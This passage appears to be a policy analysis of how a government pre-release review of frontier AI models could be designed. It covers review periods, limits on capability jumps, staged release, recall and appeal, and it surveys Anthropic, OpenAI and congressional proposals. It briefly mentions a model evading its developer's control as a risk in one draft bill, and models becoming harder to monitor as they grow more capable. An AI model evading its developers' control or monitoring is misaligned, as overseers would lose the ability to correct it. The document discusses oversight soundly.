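Officials also need a standard they can measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Common Dreams (2026) reports a stronger objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".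 This is a serious problem for a rule that certifies safeguards, but less so for a timed review, in which testers report what they found without certifying that the model is safe.

The most likely failure is that the standard is weakened or dropped when a valuable model can't meet it. In its original policy, Anthropic voluntarily set such a standard and promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to legislation or a treaty, but they had not. He also argued that a company that stopped training while others continued would lose its credibility in talking about risks. Anthropic said it would still keep its original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals.

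Anthropic's decision to give up its pledge can't prove that voluntary gates always fail, and companies have accepted delays since. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had "a real competitive cost". But those companies chose their delays and could end them. Anthropic's pledge was open-ended, and keeping it could have meant losing its place at the frontier. A gate with no set period would expose developers to the same risk, so it probably needs a law that covers every frontier developer.

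An overseer should be suspicious if a standard changes shortly before a model has to meet it. A second team could also attack models after release. If safeguards that passed the review regularly fail within days, the test is too easy.

### Limits on the size or speed of each step

When each model is only a small step beyond the last, the previous review is still a useful guide to the new one, and defenders have less to adapt to at once. A mistake is also less likely to be disastrous.

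Officials could cap how far a release may exceed the last fully reviewed model. Under a cap of 5 index points, A (1 point higher) and B (5 points) would qualify, while C (10 points) would have to arrive in at least two steps. But a developer could obey the cap and still release small steps very quickly. A minimum interval between releases would instead encourage fewer, larger steps.

A limit on points per day avoids both problems. Suppose a developer may raise the index by one point for every 20 days since its last release. It could then release A after 20 days, B after 100 and C after 200. If it submits one of these models 60 days after its last release, the tests end on day 72 for A, day 100 for B and day 130 for C. The limit delays only C, by 70 days.

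The choice of measure still matters. B would fail a rule that no release may more than double the time horizon, because its horizon rises from 4 hours to 9.

A company can comply with a limit on releases while building and using stronger models internally. In the example, staff could use C for 140 days before the public got it. A growing gap between the company's best internal model and its best public one is a sign that the rule is failing, but an overseer can see that gap only with access inside the company. Amodei's proposed wait before research use would apply to internal use directly.

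Officials can combine these designs, for example by setting a review period for each level and requiring proof of working safeguards only at level 3. Any combination needs the same procedural clauses.

### Starting and pausing the period

The period should start when testers have working access to everything they need, including the filters and enough computing power. If it started when the developer announced a model, a broken set-up could use up much of A's 14 days. Testers should have to confirm within two days that the access works, because otherwise they could delay the start by not confirming.

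The rule should pause the period only while testers are waiting for something from the developer, such as a repair or an answer. If testers lose access to B for two days and the developer then takes three more to fix a filter, B's 45-day period ends on day 50. A shortage of testers should never pause the period. Officials should also send their main questions together, so that they can't keep the review open by asking one at a time.

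### Extensions and missed deadlines

One extension should be enough for most difficult cases, and allowing repeated extensions would make the maximum mean little. A senior official outside the testing team could grant the extension after reading a written explanation of which test is unfinished and what the testers could learn with more time. For B, 20 extra days would cover four more rounds.

De Mooy wants release to be the default when the review period ends. To restrict the model for longer, the government would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state its reasons. She would also limit officials to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority.

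Automatic release gives officials a reason to hurry, but the models that are hardest to test may be released untested. Whether it is a good default depends on the length of the review period. In the earlier cost model, with $100 billion of expected harm and a daily cost of $50 million, the 31st day of review prevents about $1.1 billion in harm and the 91st about $55 million. For a model like C, automatic release is therefore a poor default after 30 days but a reasonable one after 90.

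### Staged release as an outcome

Officials could allow limited deployment when they have answered some questions but not others. C's computer-based tests end on day 53, while its human study runs until day 65. If the cyber results were reassuring, vetted network defenders could start using C, with biology requests blocked, on about day 55, 15 days before the full review ended.

Each stage needs enough users for officials to learn something from it. If one user in 10,000 would find a serious way around the safeguards, a stage with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and one with 30,000 has a 95% chance. About three people in the larger stage would find the flaw, compared with 1,000 if the developer opened the model to 10 million users at once.

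The rule should state who can join each stage, what officials will measure and when the stage ends. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had approved access to frontier models, with no published eligibility criteria. She considers this industrial policy without accountability, because researchers and smaller firms lack the standing to negotiate access. Without an end date, a stage can continue indefinitely without any official having to justify the restriction.

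### Recall and appeal

Officials need a way to act on what they learn after a release, such as the power to reverse it, which Amodei proposes. The rule could start with smaller remedies, such as requiring a repair by a certain date or switching off one feature, and reserve full withdrawal for cases where those fail. It could also require developers to keep the previous model available for a few months, so that hospitals and banks can return to it if the new one is withdrawn. For an open-weight model, officials have to decide before the developer publishes the parameters.

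According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. That is a fair criticism of any rule without an appeal, though in June Amodei called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would limit the blocking power to the four risks he names and require officials to consider a third party's assessment.

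De Mooy wants developers to receive the evidence and reasoning behind a decision (with narrow redactions for national security), to be told how to get a restriction lifted, and to be able to appeal to a different authority. Appeals also have to be quick, because a ruling that takes 60 days is of little use to a developer that replaces its leading model every 35. A ten-day limit would be more useful, and the restriction should stay in force during the appeal if the model may cause severe harm.

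### Publishing criteria and results

De Mooy's requirements for review length and appeal come from five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the US framework. Most of these questions have no public answer.

| Question | What De Mooy wants | What is public about the US framework |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public capability categories, standard of evidence and decision process | The threshold is classified |
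| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | A maximum, then release by default | Up to 30 days, with no published rule for extensions or expiry |
| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Published criteria | None |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons and an appeal | No published appeal procedure |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly figures on models, durations and outcomes; prompt notice of restrictions | Nobody has to disclose anything |

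She accepts that a security review is reasonable and that officials should classify specific technical findings. But she argues that the existence, length and outcome of a review should not be secret. Without public criteria, she writes, the process depends on officials' discretion, which rests on relationships and often politics.

Secret criteria also make the other failures harder to catch. Unless outsiders can see the threshold and the standard, they can't notice that scores bunch below the threshold or that the standard changed the week before a big release. Officials could publish both and still keep the test tasks secret, as in the public screen De Mooy suggests.

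A duty to publish also needs a consequence. If officials fail to report, De Mooy would require them to notify an inspector general or Congress and to keep a public log of waivers and extensions. Repeated failures would end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

### Revising the thresholds

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's AI law, describes the difficulty of writing rules while the technology changes. Lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait.

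Congress could define the levels in terms of harm and let an agency choose the tests and scores that mark each one. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year and 2.8-fold in six months, so the agency should revise the scores at least twice a year. New scores should apply only to models submitted afterwards. The agency should publish its reasons for each change, especially if it makes a threshold easier to stay under.

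Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that takes part of this approach. The Commerce Department would set capability thresholds after consulting developers, academics and security officials. These thresholds would determine who has to report dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them, but would not delay a release.

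### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, the legislative proposal Amodei published with his June essay, would let the government block or deter the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developers earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models, publish the results and hire at least one independent evaluator. Penalties would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic's summary of the framework includes no review period.

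A draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October was narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other agency could suspend the model.

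Review by a judge would be a strong protection against arbitrary decisions. If this had been the law in June, Commerce could not have shut down Fable 5 without showing its evidence to a court. But the word "imminent" would make the power hard to use before release. Model C's one successful break-in in five attempts shows that it has a dangerous ability, but doesn't show that an attack is about to happen.

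Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was much harsher after Amodei's November essay. Common Dreams quotes him as writing that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it included none of the measures Amodei was now recommending.

Amodei's November essay, which outlines five principles for legislation, goes further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the fifth would make it possible to block a model's training or deployment when its capabilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws. Companies would remain liable for harm even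 if they complied with the new rules.

The outline's only waiting period is the 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers even that too short and says that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Zvi points out that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so the outline's testing requirements would achieve little unless a bad result has consequences.

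OpenAI published two principles the same month. One is that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The other is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

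The first principle resembles a limit on capability steps, but it would cap how capable a model can be, not how much more capable it is than the previous model. The second extends the "release when safeguards work" rule to progress in general. OpenAI sets no threshold values, pass marks or number of days, so nobody could yet use the principles to decide when model C may be released.

### Bills in Congress

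The broadest proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an audit twice a year. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Labour unions and consumer groups opposed this restriction.

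The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that they introduced the draft's safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification.

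Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. These periods limit how long the government can restrict a dangerous model and are not review periods for every new model. The summary also describes yearly audits, while the June draft called for them twice a year. A developer releasing a model every 35 days would release about ten models between yearly audits, or about five between twice-yearly ones.

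Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. An emergency power would be of little use in a case like Model C, where officials might have good evidence that the safeguards were weak but no evidence of imminent harm.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to a pre-release review in 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* mentions no time limit for the testing. If the bill sets none, slow testing could delay models indefinitely.

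Common Dreams reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The pause has no fixed length and could last months or many years.

| Proposal | Control over models | Days or hours it sets |
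|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Government may block or deter deployment | None in its summary |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A judge may suspend a model | 72 hours for evaluators to report |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Government may block training or deployment | 60 to 90 days before research use |
| OpenAI's principles, November 2026 | Safeguards required at each threshold | None |
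| Great American AI Act, June draft | Audits and incident reports | 15 days or 24 hours for incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Emergency orders | About 45 days, then up to 90, for orders |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | None | 7 days for incident reports |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Testing before sale | None reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, and a pause until regulations exist | None reported |

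No public account of these proposals gives a fixed review period before release, so Congress has no direct alternative to the 30 days in Trump's order. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that the separate bills could be recombined for a vote in December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could pass a bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may not welcome it.
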